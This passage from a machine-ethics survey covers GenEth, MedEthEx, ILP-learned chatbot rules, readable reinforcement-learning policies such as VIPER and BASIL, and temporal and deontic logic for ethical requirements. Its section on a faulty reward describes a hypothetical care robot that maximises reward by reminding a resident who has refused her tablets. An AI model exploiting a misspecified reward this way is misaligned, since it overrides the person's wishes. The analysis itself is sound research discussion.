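*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a program that prompts an ethicist for judgments about cases and uses inductive logic programming (ILP) to learn a principle from them for deciding which of two actions is ethically preferable. In the main example, a car must either take control or leave the driver in charge when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

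The ethicist identifies the features that matter, and each feature creates a duty to maximise or minimise it. The five duties in the driving example are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit, and prevent imminent harm to people. Each action is represented as a tuple, an ordered list of five whole numbers showing how far the action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty.

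In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) because it avoids the collision, leaves the lane and overrides the driver. Leaving the driver in charge scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in charge, so GenEth subtracts the first tuple from the second. The values the two actions share cancel out, which leaves the positive case, (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). Subtracting the other way round gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2, 0, 0).

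Anderson and Anderson give six such cases. The numbers in the table are the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object ahead; driver moves into a clear lane | leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of lane, nothing ahead | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
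| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | leave driver in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Hay bale ahead, vehicle close behind; driver starts to brake | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver far above the speed limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Person ahead; driver has not begun to brake | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

For each duty, Δ is the first action's score minus the second action's. A principle consists of clauses that set lower bounds on these differences. The first action counts as preferable if the differences meet all the bounds in at least one clause.

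Case 1 involves only collision, lane and autonomy, with scores from −1 to 1, so each difference lies between −2 and 2. GenEth starts with the bounds (−2, −2, −2). Every pair of actions meets these, so at first all actions count as equally preferable. It then raises the bounds until the negative case, (0, 0, −2), no longer meets them. Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough:

Δautonomy ≥ −1

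For case 2, this principle gives exactly the wrong answer, because it favours leaving the drifting driver in charge. GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds, now with both cases. To exclude both negative cases, the first clause has to require Δlane ≥ −1 as well as Δautonomy ≥ −1. But that also excludes the positive version of case 2, where the difference in autonomy is −2. GenEth therefore adds a second clause and raises its lane bound. A bound of 0 would still let in the negative version of case 1, in which lane-keeping makes no difference, so the bound has to rise to 1:

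(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

Now the car takes control from the drifting driver, but still leaves the driver in case 1 alone.

Case 3 introduces speed and harm but doesn't change the principle, which already gives the right answer, though for a poor reason. The principle leaves the driver in charge because this respects the driver's autonomy, regardless of the passenger's need for a hospital. Case 4 adds a clause for preventing collisions and adds the condition Δharm ≥ −3 to the clause about autonomy.

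At this stage the principle is still dangerous. In case 6, where someone is standing in front of the car, leaving the driver in charge is worse by 2 on preventing harm. The bound of −3 allows that, so a car using the four-case principle would let the driver hit the person. Learning from all six cases corrects this and produces the final principle, under which one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses holds:

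1. Δlane ≥ 1
2. Δcollision ≥ 1
3. Δharm ≥ 1
4. Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1
5. Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1

The fourth clause lets the car stop a speeding driver unless doing so would cause appreciably more harm, as it would if the driver were on the way to the hospital. Because GenEth records which cases each clause covers, a car that takes control from a drifting driver could cite clause 1 and the ethicist's verdict on case 2.

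### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested whether other ethicists would accept GenEth's verdicts by giving five of them an "Ethical Turing Test" of 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from four areas in which GenEth had learned a principle: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists chose the same action as the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority did on each of the other 11.

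About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, which GenEth's principles were built to fit. The driving questions included all six training cases and only two new ones, one about mild speeding and one about a hay bale with no vehicle close behind. One of the five ethicists was also a member of the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent.

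The training questions still have some value for checking whether other ethicists share the verdicts that GenEth learned from, but they don't test how well a principle extends to new cases. Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to rise if the questions bring out the relevant ethical features more clearly. It probably would, but partly because the wording would prompt the ethicists to consider those features.

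The test validates the principles by comparing them with what ethicists want on a sample of cases, although Anderson and Anderson call the principles "verified". Formal verification would require a proof that, for example, the car never prefers an action that does worse at preventing harm to people. The score ranges in the six driving cases allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations of differences, and eight driving questions cannot represent all of them. A later section describes a logical check of the principle itself.

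An untested case where the principle fails is easy to find. Suppose a driver who is keeping to the lane is about to hit someone, and the car could take over and swerve into an empty lane. On the same scales, taking control is worse by 2 on lane-keeping and autonomy and better by 2 on preventing harm. Clause 3 therefore favors taking control, while clause 1 favors leaving the driver in charge. This amounts to a tie, so the principle gives no reason to save the person. None of the six training cases set lane-keeping against preventing harm.

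Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle learned from so few cases does not cover every situation an assisted-driving system might encounter. They regard its results for untested cases as provisional and expect more cases to refine it.

### When a few cases are enough

MedEthEx, an earlier program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, had even fewer training cases but performed better. It was designed to advise health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The decision involves three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting autonomy. The scores for these duties allow 18 possible cases, and the program learned from four of them.

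- A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The worker should accept.
- A patient refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours about it. The worker should accept.
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he no longer has cancer. The worker should try again.
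- A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, because he is depressed and resigned to being an outcast. The worker should try again.

MedEthEx learned four clauses of lower bounds. Together they mean that the worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would either prevent any harm or greatly improve the patient's life.

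These verdicts settle most of the other 14 cases by simple comparison. If a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, so the antibiotic case settles all nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. Similar comparisons settle all but two of the rest. In those two, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the treatment would prevent harm (some in one case, severe in the other) without improving the patient's quality of life. The program's answer in both is to try again, because its clause covers any kind of case for which it was given no negative case. Anderson and colleagues admit that such extensions can be "somewhat speculative" and would revise a clause if a contrary verdict turned up.

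Four cases were nearly enough because the ethicists had chosen them well and the duties could vary in only a few ways. Driving involves more duties, which can conflict in more ways, so more of the rule has to be guessed when there are only a handful of verdicts.

The same four cases show why the program learns clauses instead of giving each duty a weight. Let *h*, *q* and *a* be positive weights for preventing harm, improving quality of life and respecting autonomy. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is better by 2 on each of the first two duties and worse by 2 on autonomy, so it scores higher only if *h* + *q* is greater than *a*. In the antibiotic case, accepting is better by 3 on autonomy and worse by 4 on each of the other duties, so 3*a* must be greater than 4(*h* + *q*). No positive weights can satisfy both conditions. A clause avoids the problem because it can make a fully autonomous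 refusal decisive however much is at stake. An older program called W.D. chose the action with the highest weighted sum of duties, and Dyoub and colleagues mistakenly attribute this method to MedEthEx.

### Rules for a customer-service chatbot

Abeer Dyoub and Stefania Costantini at the University of L'Aquila and Francesca Lisi at the University of Bari start from the facts of a case rather than scoring duties. Companies have codes of ethics that require honesty or confidentiality, but these are too abstract to determine whether a particular reply to a customer is acceptable. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), they set out to learn more detailed rules from replies that a person had judged. They first used the rules to assess human employees, with the eventual aim of creating ethical chatbots.

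Their method combines ILP with answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to rules with exceptions. A programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a solver finds the sets of conclusions, if any, that satisfy them all. ILP adds new rules to those the programmer has written. One of the hand-written rules, for example, was that giving a customer incorrect information is unethical.

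In the worked example, a customer asks about a product, and the employee praises it as environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. The trainer judges this reply unethical, so the learner receives it, along with two invented replies, as positive examples of unethical replies. Two acceptable replies serve as negative examples. The background knowledge records whether each reply is a "sensitive slogan" and whether it is relevant. The learner may use only these two conditions and their opposites.

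An ILP program called XHAIL then works in three phases. It lists the conclusions it has to account for, namely that three particular replies are unethical. For each of them it collects all the permitted conditions that hold, which gives a very specific rule. Finally, it replaces the particular replies with a variable and removes any conditions and duplicate rules it doesn't need. It produced this rule, in which V stands for any reply:

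unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)

The rule is sensible, but the examples do not show that it needs both conditions. All three unethical replies are sensitive and irrelevant, and both acceptable ones are neither, so either condition alone would separate them. A learner that searched for the shortest rule could have stopped at "sensitive slogan". That rule would have classified an employee's reply as unethical for mentioning environmental benefits to a customer who had asked about them. To justify both conditions, the examples would have needed to include an acceptable reply that was sensitive but relevant, and another that was irrelevant but not sensitive.

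Learning this rule took 1.7 seconds on a laptop. Dyoub and colleagues added two further cases, each with its own set of examples. In one, an employee gives one client's information to another without checking that the second is authorised to have it. In the other, an employee tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials, which the trainer judges unprofessional even if it is true. XHAIL learned a rule for each of the three cases in 9.4 seconds in total. The time for the final phase rose by a factor of 160, from 0.055 to 8.8 seconds. Dyoub and colleagues acknowledge that XHAIL scales poorly to larger sets of examples and must relearn everything whenever a new case arrives.

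*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) applies ILED, a program that revises its rules as cases arrive, to six cases from a simulated chatbot. In the first, the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight without evidence. This answer is judged unethical, and from it ILED learns the rule that every answer is unethical. The second case is an acceptable answer backed by evidence, so ILED narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence. By the fourth case, ILED has added a rule against spreading false beliefs, after processing an answer that played on the customer's emotions but was acceptable because it spread no false beliefs.

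The evaluation goes little beyond these illustrations. Dyoub and colleagues ran ILED on "a small set of examples" and left a test in real conversations to future work. Neither paper reports how often the learned rules correctly judge replies that were not used in training. Dyoub and Costantini (2020), in *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics*, also call their tests of a couple of ILP programs preliminary. The chatbot rules therefore have less evidence behind them than GenEth's principles, which were at least compared with the judgments of ethicists outside the project.

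### Disagreement among the judges

Anderson and colleagues accept that a program can learn an ethical principle from judged cases only to the extent that experts agree about those cases. Anderson and Anderson also argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect such disagreement to be less common in the areas where people will use autonomous systems, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat each other. The test gives this some support. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to reconsider a patient's refusal of treatment, a decision that Anderson and Anderson think is unlikely to be given to a machine because it is so ethically sensitive.

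A care robot may still face a contested case at night, when even doing nothing is a choice. At best it can call a nurse, if people have agreed to handle contested cases that way. It is also unclear whose agreement counts, since five ethicists might all approve a rule about waking residents that most residents would dislike.

GenEth can help find the source of a disagreement. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction. The ethicist must name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider scale, so that one case can involve more of a feature than the other. Two ethicists who disagree can use the same scores to find out whether they see different features, see them to different degrees, or weigh them differently. But adding features can also protect a mistaken verdict, because someone determined to keep it can nearly always find some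 feature that differs between two cases.

### Who chooses the conditions

The people who describe the cases may settle more of the ethics than the learner does. In the hospital case, leaving the driver in charge scores 1 for preventing imminent harm, and taking control scores −1. Whoever assigns those scores has decided the hard question, whether the passenger's need justifies the danger to everyone else on the road, before the learner begins. Anderson and Anderson also leave out probability, relying on other components of the car to work out the current scores and how likely they are to be right.

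Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade duties on a scale from −2 to 2. Their method avoids the numbers but has much the same difficulty, because anyone who labels a reply "sensitive" and "not relevant" has already made most of the ethical judgment against it. The learner finds which combinations of labels go with a bad verdict and applies them consistently.

Cropper and colleagues report that ILP in general is commonly criticized for relying on hand-crafted background knowledge, since suitable knowledge can be difficult and expensive to obtain. One response is predicate invention, in which the learner defines new conditions for itself, but most ILP systems do not support it. It could also make the rules harder to read, because an invented condition has a name such as "inv1", and a nurse would have to study its definition to find out what it meant.

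Researchers are still developing the approach. *Learning Domain Ethical Principles from Interactions with Users* (Lisi, 2022) applied it to a dialogue system that learns from its users. *Towards Practical Ethics for AI* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) proposes a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with a couple of medical case studies. Dargasz's delivery robot also learns from a person's verdicts, but it does not search through possible rules.

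Someone must translate a conversation into logical facts before the chatbot learner can start. A language model could do this translation or suggest conditions that the trainer had overlooked. An ILP program could then check that the resulting rules fit all the verdicts, but it could not check that the cases were described accurately. If the language model recorded a false health claim as supported by evidence, a rule against unsupported claims would not apply to it.

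## Learning rule-based policies by trial and error

A learner that works from verdicts needs a person to judge every case. Reinforcement learning replaces the verdicts with a numerical reward, so an agent can practise thousands of times in simulation without anyone watching. But a reward carries less information than a verdict. An ethicist can say that the car should have left the driver in charge, whereas a reward only scores the action the agent tried, and may arrive long after it.

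Some researchers search directly for rules that earn a high reward. Others first train a neural network, which is usually easier, and then copy its behaviour into rules.

### Inferring a rule for each action

Suppose the care robot has practised in simulation until its table of 48 scores is complete. For the action "remind", the situations where reminding scored best can serve as positive examples and the rest as negative. A logical learner can then look for a rule that separates them, much as it did with the nurses' verdicts.

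Orten combined reinforcement learning with a logical reasoning engine. A simulated assistant robot had to infer the correct rule for each of its possible actions from its true-or-false perceptions. Orten built the ethical guideline into the environment, so the experiment tested whether the robot could recover it in readable form. Orten then repeated the test in environments with more actions and perceptions.

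The robot recovered fairly simple rules that matched the environment, but the rules it learned in more complex environments generalized poorly. The method also scaled badly in the amount of background knowledge Orten had to supply.

A robot needs many more rules when each rule lacks generality. A robot with ten true-or-false perceptions can meet 1,024 situations. The rule "if medication is due and the person is not asleep, remind" covers 256 of them, because each condition halves the number. A rule that mentions all ten perceptions covers only one. A robot that learned such specific rules would need 256 of them to cover the same situations, and it would have no guidance in any situation it had not met in training. Few people would read all 256 rules, even though each one would be readable.

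The need for background knowledge is arguably the more serious problem. The care robot's four perceptions allowed 81 possible rules for an action, but ten perceptions would allow 59,049 and 30 would allow about 206 trillion. Background knowledge can make such a search manageable by specifying which conditions belong together. But the more of it the designers have to write, the closer they come to writing the rules themselves, which Robbins thinks they should do.

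The result in Orten's master's thesis is modest. It shows that an agent can find simple rules that someone has hidden in a synthetic environment where perceptions are always clear-cut, but whether those rules are good depends on the person who hid them.

### Evolving whole lists of rules

In many tasks, no single action is right or wrong by itself. For example, a driver rocking a car out of a ditch has to roll backwards before going forwards, and the benefit comes only at the end. One solution is to score complete policies instead of separate actions, as *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) does with an evolutionary search.

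A policy in BASIL is an ordered list of rules. Each condition compares one measurement with a threshold, such as "speed is greater than 0". The program reads the list from the top and carries out the first rule whose conditions all hold. If none applies, it takes a fallback action.

The search begins with 200 random lists. It runs each of them for five episodes, an episode being one attempt at the task, and keeps the best quarter. It then produces new lists by joining the beginning of one survivor to the end of another and by randomly changing, adding or deleting rules. The score that decides survival is

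fitness = mean return − λ × number of conditions

where the return is the total reward in an episode and λ sets the price of complexity. An archive keeps the best list found for each combination of length and average threshold, so that designers can choose a shorter list over a slightly better one.

Shahnazari and colleagues tested BASIL on three standard control problems and compared it with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. A higher return is better in all three problems.

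| Task | BASIL's mean return | Rules, not counting the fallback | Network's mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a moving cart | 500.0 | 1 | 500.0 |
| MountainCar: rock a car out of a valley | −88.7 | 5 | −108.2 |
| Acrobot: swing a two-link arm upwards | −75.1 | 3 | −94.2 |

The CartPole policy pushes right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. BASIL found this policy in under four seconds, while the network took about a minute and had more than 30,000 parameters.

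These results come from single or "typical" runs, so BASIL's leads over the network in the other two tasks could partly be luck. BASIL is faster because each attempt requires so little computation, but it needs far more attempts. Running 200 lists for five episodes over five generations takes about 5,000 attempts at CartPole, whereas the network needed 360. This trade-off works well in a simulator but would be terrible for a robot that has to practise on residents.

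Several of the printed rules have no effect. In MountainCar, the third rule applies to every position above 0.30 and the fourth to every position below 0.60, so the program can never reach the fifth rule or the fallback. In practice, the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. In Acrobot, only the second rule makes any difference, because the first requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible, and the third chooses the same action as the fallback. Shahnazari and colleagues nevertheless describe each of the three as a "distinct behavioral motif", so they seem to have misread their own rules, even though the rules are perfectly legible.

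### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) observed in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that neural networks are easy to train but hard to verify, while decision trees are easy to verify but hard to train. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each path from the first question to an end point, or leaf, is an if-then rule. When they used an existing form of reinforcement learning to train a tree on a cart-pole task, it scored only 104.3 out of a possible 200 points after 200,000 attempts.

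Their algorithm, VIPER, has the tree learn from a trained network instead:

1. Run a policy in simulation and record the situations it meets. The network acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later round.
2. Label each recorded situation with the action the network would take there.
3. Weight each situation by how costly a mistake there could be, and draw a new sample in proportion to the weights.
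4. Fit a decision tree to this sample.
5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best.

The tree has to act in the later rounds because its mistakes lead to situations the network would have avoided. If the network never wakes residents at night, its own runs contain no examples of how to treat a resident who has been woken and is angry. Once the tree has woken a resident, the network can label that situation too. This procedure comes from an earlier method called DAgger, and VIPER adds the weighting.

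Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows the network's policy. Let V(s) be the same quantity when the agent also takes the network's preferred action in *s*. The weight is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

A situation's weight is the difference in reward between the network's choice and the worst available action. If every action leads to the same reward, the weight is zero and the situation is left out of the sample.

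A small example uses the care robot's rewards from the first section and ignores anything that happens later. Suppose there are 100 recorded situations. In 90 of them, a dose is due and the resident is awake. In six, a dose is due and she is asleep. The other four are emergencies, and she is awake in all of them.

| Situation | Number | Network's action | V(s) | Worst Q(s, a) | Weight | Share of weighted sample |
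|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 4 | call for help | 10 | 0 | 10 | 25% |
| Dose due, asleep | 6 | wait | 0 | −5 | 5 | 19% |
| Dose due, awake | 90 | remind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 56% |

Suppose the tree can contain only one question. Without weights, the best question is "Is she asleep?", which gives the wrong action in four situations out of 100. Those four are the emergencies, in which the robot offers her tablets. With weights, the best question is "Is there an emergency?" The robot then makes six mistakes instead of four, but it loses 30 points in total instead of 40. A second question would remove the mistakes in either tree.

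Bastani and colleagues also give a more extreme example of how misleading simple agreement can be. An agent moves along a row of positions, and the best plan is to go left to one particular spot, then turn down to collect a large reward. Always going left agrees with this plan everywhere except at that spot but earns nothing, while always going right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as large a reward at the other end of the row.

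Bastani and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for a general version of the weighted method. The guarantee does not strictly cover VIPER, because it requires a kind of optimisation that is not possible when fitting decision trees. The evidence for the trees is therefore mainly experimental. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds already extracted from the screen, VIPER's tree won every point, as its teacher did. It had 769 nodes, counting both questions and leaves, whereas the DAgger tree that achieved the same result had 7,967. A tree with three nodes kept a pole upright on a moving cart. A later section describes what they proved about some of these trees.

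Bastani and colleagues intend the tree to replace the network, so the tree itself determines what the robot does. Any disagreement between the tree and the network affects how well the robot acts, but not whether the explanation is true. Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations would apply if the network stayed in control and the tree only explained it.

### How many rules a good policy needs

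VIPER needed a tree of 127 nodes (64 rules) to score 20 in Pong, and one of 769 nodes (385 rules) to score the maximum of 21. For half-cheetah, a simulation in which a two-legged body has to run, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below its teacher, 4,014 against 4,189. That tree contains nearly 5,000 rules about joint angles, which is probably more than anyone would read.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a manuscript still under revision, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured the effect of limiting tree size by copying trained networks into trees of at most 1,024 leaves, without VIPER's weighting.

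| Task | Network's mean return | Tree's mean return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander, separate engine commands | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous thrust | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walking) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In the simpler tasks, the tree performed almost as well as the network it copied. In one version of LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, the tree even outperformed the network, possibly because the network had overfitted. In the two locomotion tasks, the tree lost roughly half the return. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on the number of leaves caused this loss.

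They then made the trees smaller. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and runs the policy again. If the return has fallen too far, the program restores the batch, divides it in two and tries each half. For LunarLander with continuous thrust, this reduced the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the mean return fell from 236 to 206. At 116 leaves the mean return was only 138, so the tree did better after losing most of its remaining rules. The returns also varied widely between landings, with standard deviations between about 90 and 170, so the tree size with the best mean return will partly owe its position to luck.

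Pruning by visits is worrying for an ethical agent because its most important rules may be the least used. Ringer and Tokic check the return after each cut because they know that some rarely visited nodes are crucial, but the check only helps if the crucial situation occurs during it. Suppose a resident has an emergency on one night in 1,000, and each check simulates 100 nights. About nine checks in ten will contain no emergency, and the program can then delete the rule "if there is an emergency, call for help" without lowering the return. VIPER's weighting would protect that rule if the recorded situations included an emergency. Designers can solve the problem for either method by deliberately simulating emergencies, but only the kinds they have thought of.

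The number of leaves is also a crude measure of readability. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure conditions. They did not test their trees on readers.

### Rules for continuous actions

The care robot chooses between three actions, but a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to decide how hard to pull. An ordinary decision tree can only approximate the force in steps, with a separate leaf for each amount. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of rules by making each one more expressive. A condition may combine several measurements, for example "twice the speed plus the position is less than 3", and the action is a formula instead of a fixed value.

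ORCAID runs the trained network and groups the situations that arise into clusters, so that the most common ones do not dominate. It then generates new situations close to the cluster centres and records the network's action in each. From these it builds a tree, fits a formula in each leaf and drops any measurement that hardly improves the fit. It merges neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both. As in VIPER, the resulting policy acts in the simulator, and the network labels the situations in which the policy's action differs significantly from its own.

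In the continuous version of MountainCar, two learned rules performed as well as the network. If any of three conditions holds, the first rule sets the acceleration to 0.8*x* + 0.4, where *x* is the car's position. Otherwise, the second sets it to 0.6*x* − 0.5*v* − 0.9, where *v* is the car's velocity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give this policy a size of 16, which counts the numbers in the conditions and formulas as well as the conditions each rule uses. Whether two such rules are easier to follow than 20 simple ones is debatable, because a nurse can picture "if she is asleep, wait" but not a weighted sum of position and velocity.

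Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's policies generally retained more of the network's return than ordinary trees or the two other rule-learning methods tested, Cubist and RuleFit. Cubist came closest. It did slightly better on HalfCheetah, but the difference was not statistically significant, and its models were consistently larger than ORCAID's. Ordinary trees and RuleFit sometimes kept less than 75 per cent of the network's return. The ordinary trees learned in much the same way as VIPER's but without the weights, so the comparison did not test VIPER itself.

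Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also measured fidelity, or how closely the rules reproduce the network's actions. ORCAID and Cubist had the highest fidelity. But higher fidelity did not always bring a higher return, since small errors can build up until the robot is in a situation the network would never have reached. They judged readability by the size of the models and by ratings from six language models, and left a survey of human readers to future work.

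The extracted rules could also improve the network's performance. Many of these tasks are symmetrical, so a rule that works for a pole leaning left should also work, in mirror image, for one leaning right. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored some of the rules and let them override the network. In a swimming task this improved the network's return in 61 per cent of attempts, by 4.2 per cent at best. The network had learned to perform better on one side than the other, and the readable rules helped to expose the difference.

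### Where the ethics enters

None of the experiments with BASIL, VIPER, pruning or ORCAID concerned ethics. To use these methods for an ethical agent, designers have to build the ethics into some part of the learning process, most commonly the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed papers published before January 2024 and sorted them by which part of that process the researchers had changed. They list 22 papers in which researchers changed the reward, eight in which they changed the policy, and a few in which they changed something else. (They give their total as 62 papers in one place and 48 in another.) They have no category for symbolic or readable policies, so the review cannot show how common such policies are. The only system they describe as learning explicit ethical rules is GenEth, which they cite as earlier work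 that did not use reinforcement learning.

Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers often treat ethics as an additional reward alongside the one for the task. The agent can then trade one against the other. If a robot loses 5 points for waking a resident and gains 6 for delivering an important tablet on time, it will wake her. That may be right, but the choice follows from the two numbers, and the designers may never have considered the case. Other researchers treat ethics as a constraint that the agent has to respect while it pursues its task. Some require the agent to respect the constraint during training as well.

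Rules make constraints easier to apply. An evolutionary search could check each candidate rule list against all 16 of the care robot's situations and discard any that would have the robot remind a sleeping resident, whatever the list's return. Constraints are harder to apply when a tree copies a network, because the tree may violate a constraint where the copy is inexact, even if the network always satisfies it. Designers therefore have to check the tree separately.

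Designers can also supply some of the rules themselves. In an ordered list like BASIL's, a handwritten rule at the top takes priority over the rules the search places below it. The care home could fix "if there is an emergency, call for help" at the top and leave the rest to learning. Bastani and colleagues similarly repaired one of their Pong trees by adding a question at the top that led to a safer action. Supplied rules can also supervise a neural policy from outside, as in the reasoner of Neufeld and colleagues, which a later section discusses.

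### Readable rules from a faulty reward

If the reward is wrong, a better search only finds the wrong policy more reliably. Suppose the care robot earns its usual 10 points for an emergency call and 1 for a timely reminder, loses 5 for waking someone, and has no other rewards or penalties. These seemingly reasonable rewards don't account for refusal, so a reminder given after the resident has said no still earns a point. They also include no penalty for a false alarm or for a reminder when no medication is due.

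This policy therefore earns the highest possible reward in every situation:

- If the resident is awake and there is no emergency, remind her.
- Otherwise, call for help.

The bad policy reminds her about her tablets all day and calls a nurse whenever she falls asleep. It scores 82 points in total over the 16 situations, while the designers' rules score 81 because respecting her refusal loses them a point. The bad policy is also simpler, with two conditions, whereas the designers' rules need four even as an ordered list. A search that rewards both a high return and brevity, as BASIL does, would rank it higher on both counts.

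VIPER would not correct the fault either. A network trained on these rewards would learn to remind a resident who has refused. VIPER's weights come from the same rewards, so respecting her refusal would count as a mistake.

Something similar happened in a VIPER experiment that had no ethical content. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart and extracted a tree from it, and both achieved the maximum reward. They also wanted the controller to be stable, meaning that the cart and pole would settle at their target position. Neither the network nor the tree was stable, because they were rewarded only for keeping the pole above a certain height. The researchers obtained a stable tree by copying a controller from engineering that is designed for stability, instead of the network.

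Readable rules make such a fault easier to notice. Any nurse who saw the two rules above would object before the robot reached a resident. But this policy has only two rules, and its faults are crude. In a tree with 385 leaves, a missing condition about refusal would be much harder to spot, and a reader would have to be looking for it.

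## Writing ethical requirements that a program can check

A program can search a tree with 385 leaves for a missing condition about refusal, but only if someone has first stated precisely what a refusal requires of the robot. Codes of ethics include principles such as respecting autonomy or avoiding harm, but they are rarely this precise. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues judged that engineers could not yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a checking tool. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) adds that what people find obviously reasonable in a given situation is very hard to write down as requirements.

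Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, divide the writing of ethical requirements into steps. Their example is a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. A group that should include users, lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers starts from a principle such as autonomy. The group chooses a proxy for the principle that the robot can detect, such as the person's assent to a call for help. It then links the proxy to a capability, in this case voice recognition, and writes a rule that uses the proxy. If the robot lacks the capability, the designers have to add it or give up the rule.

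Much of the ethical judgment is in choosing the proxy. Autonomy covers far more than assent to a phone call, but once assent is chosen as the proxy, it is all the program checks.

### "Always", "eventually" and "ought"

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For the care robot, designers might write:

□(emergency → ◇ call for help)

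The formula means that at every moment, if there is an emergency, the robot calls for help then or later. Without the brackets, it would mean that if there is an emergency at every moment, the robot eventually calls. A robot that never calls would satisfy that version as long as the emergency ended at some point. Even the correct version sets no deadline, so a call made days later would satisfy it.

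Deontic logic has a symbol for obligation, usually O:

asleep → O(not remind)

The deontic formula means that if the person is asleep, the robot ought not to remind her. If the robot reminds her while she is asleep, the temporal formula "always, if she is asleep, the robot does not remind her" is false. The deontic formula can still be true, because an obligation can still apply when the robot violates it.

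A temporal formula is enough for a simple ban, since the designers only want to know whether the robot ever breaks the ban. But Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argued that temporal logic alone is unsuitable for reasoning about obligations. The paper used a deontic logic to analyse Intel's proposed driving-safety rules and derived undesirable consequences from them.

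### Exceptions and broken duties

Exceptions cause trouble in either kind of logic. Suppose the designers write "always, if medication is due and the resident is awake, remind her", and later add "always, if the resident has refused, do not remind her". No robot can satisfy both when the resident is awake and has refused a dose that is due. The designers have to insert "and has not refused" into the first formula, and do the same for every later exception.

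Some duties arise only when another duty has been broken. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. In temporal logic, "the cabinet is always full" becomes false the first time the cabinet is not full. The whole specification then fails whether or not the agent places an order, so the check cannot distinguish an agent that orders more medicine from one that does nothing.

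The simplest deontic logic has a different problem. Suppose the nurses also dislike needless orders, and the designers write:

1. The cabinet ought to be full.
2. It ought to be that, if the cabinet is full, the robot places no order.
3. If the cabinet is not full, the robot ought to place an order.
4. The cabinet is not full.

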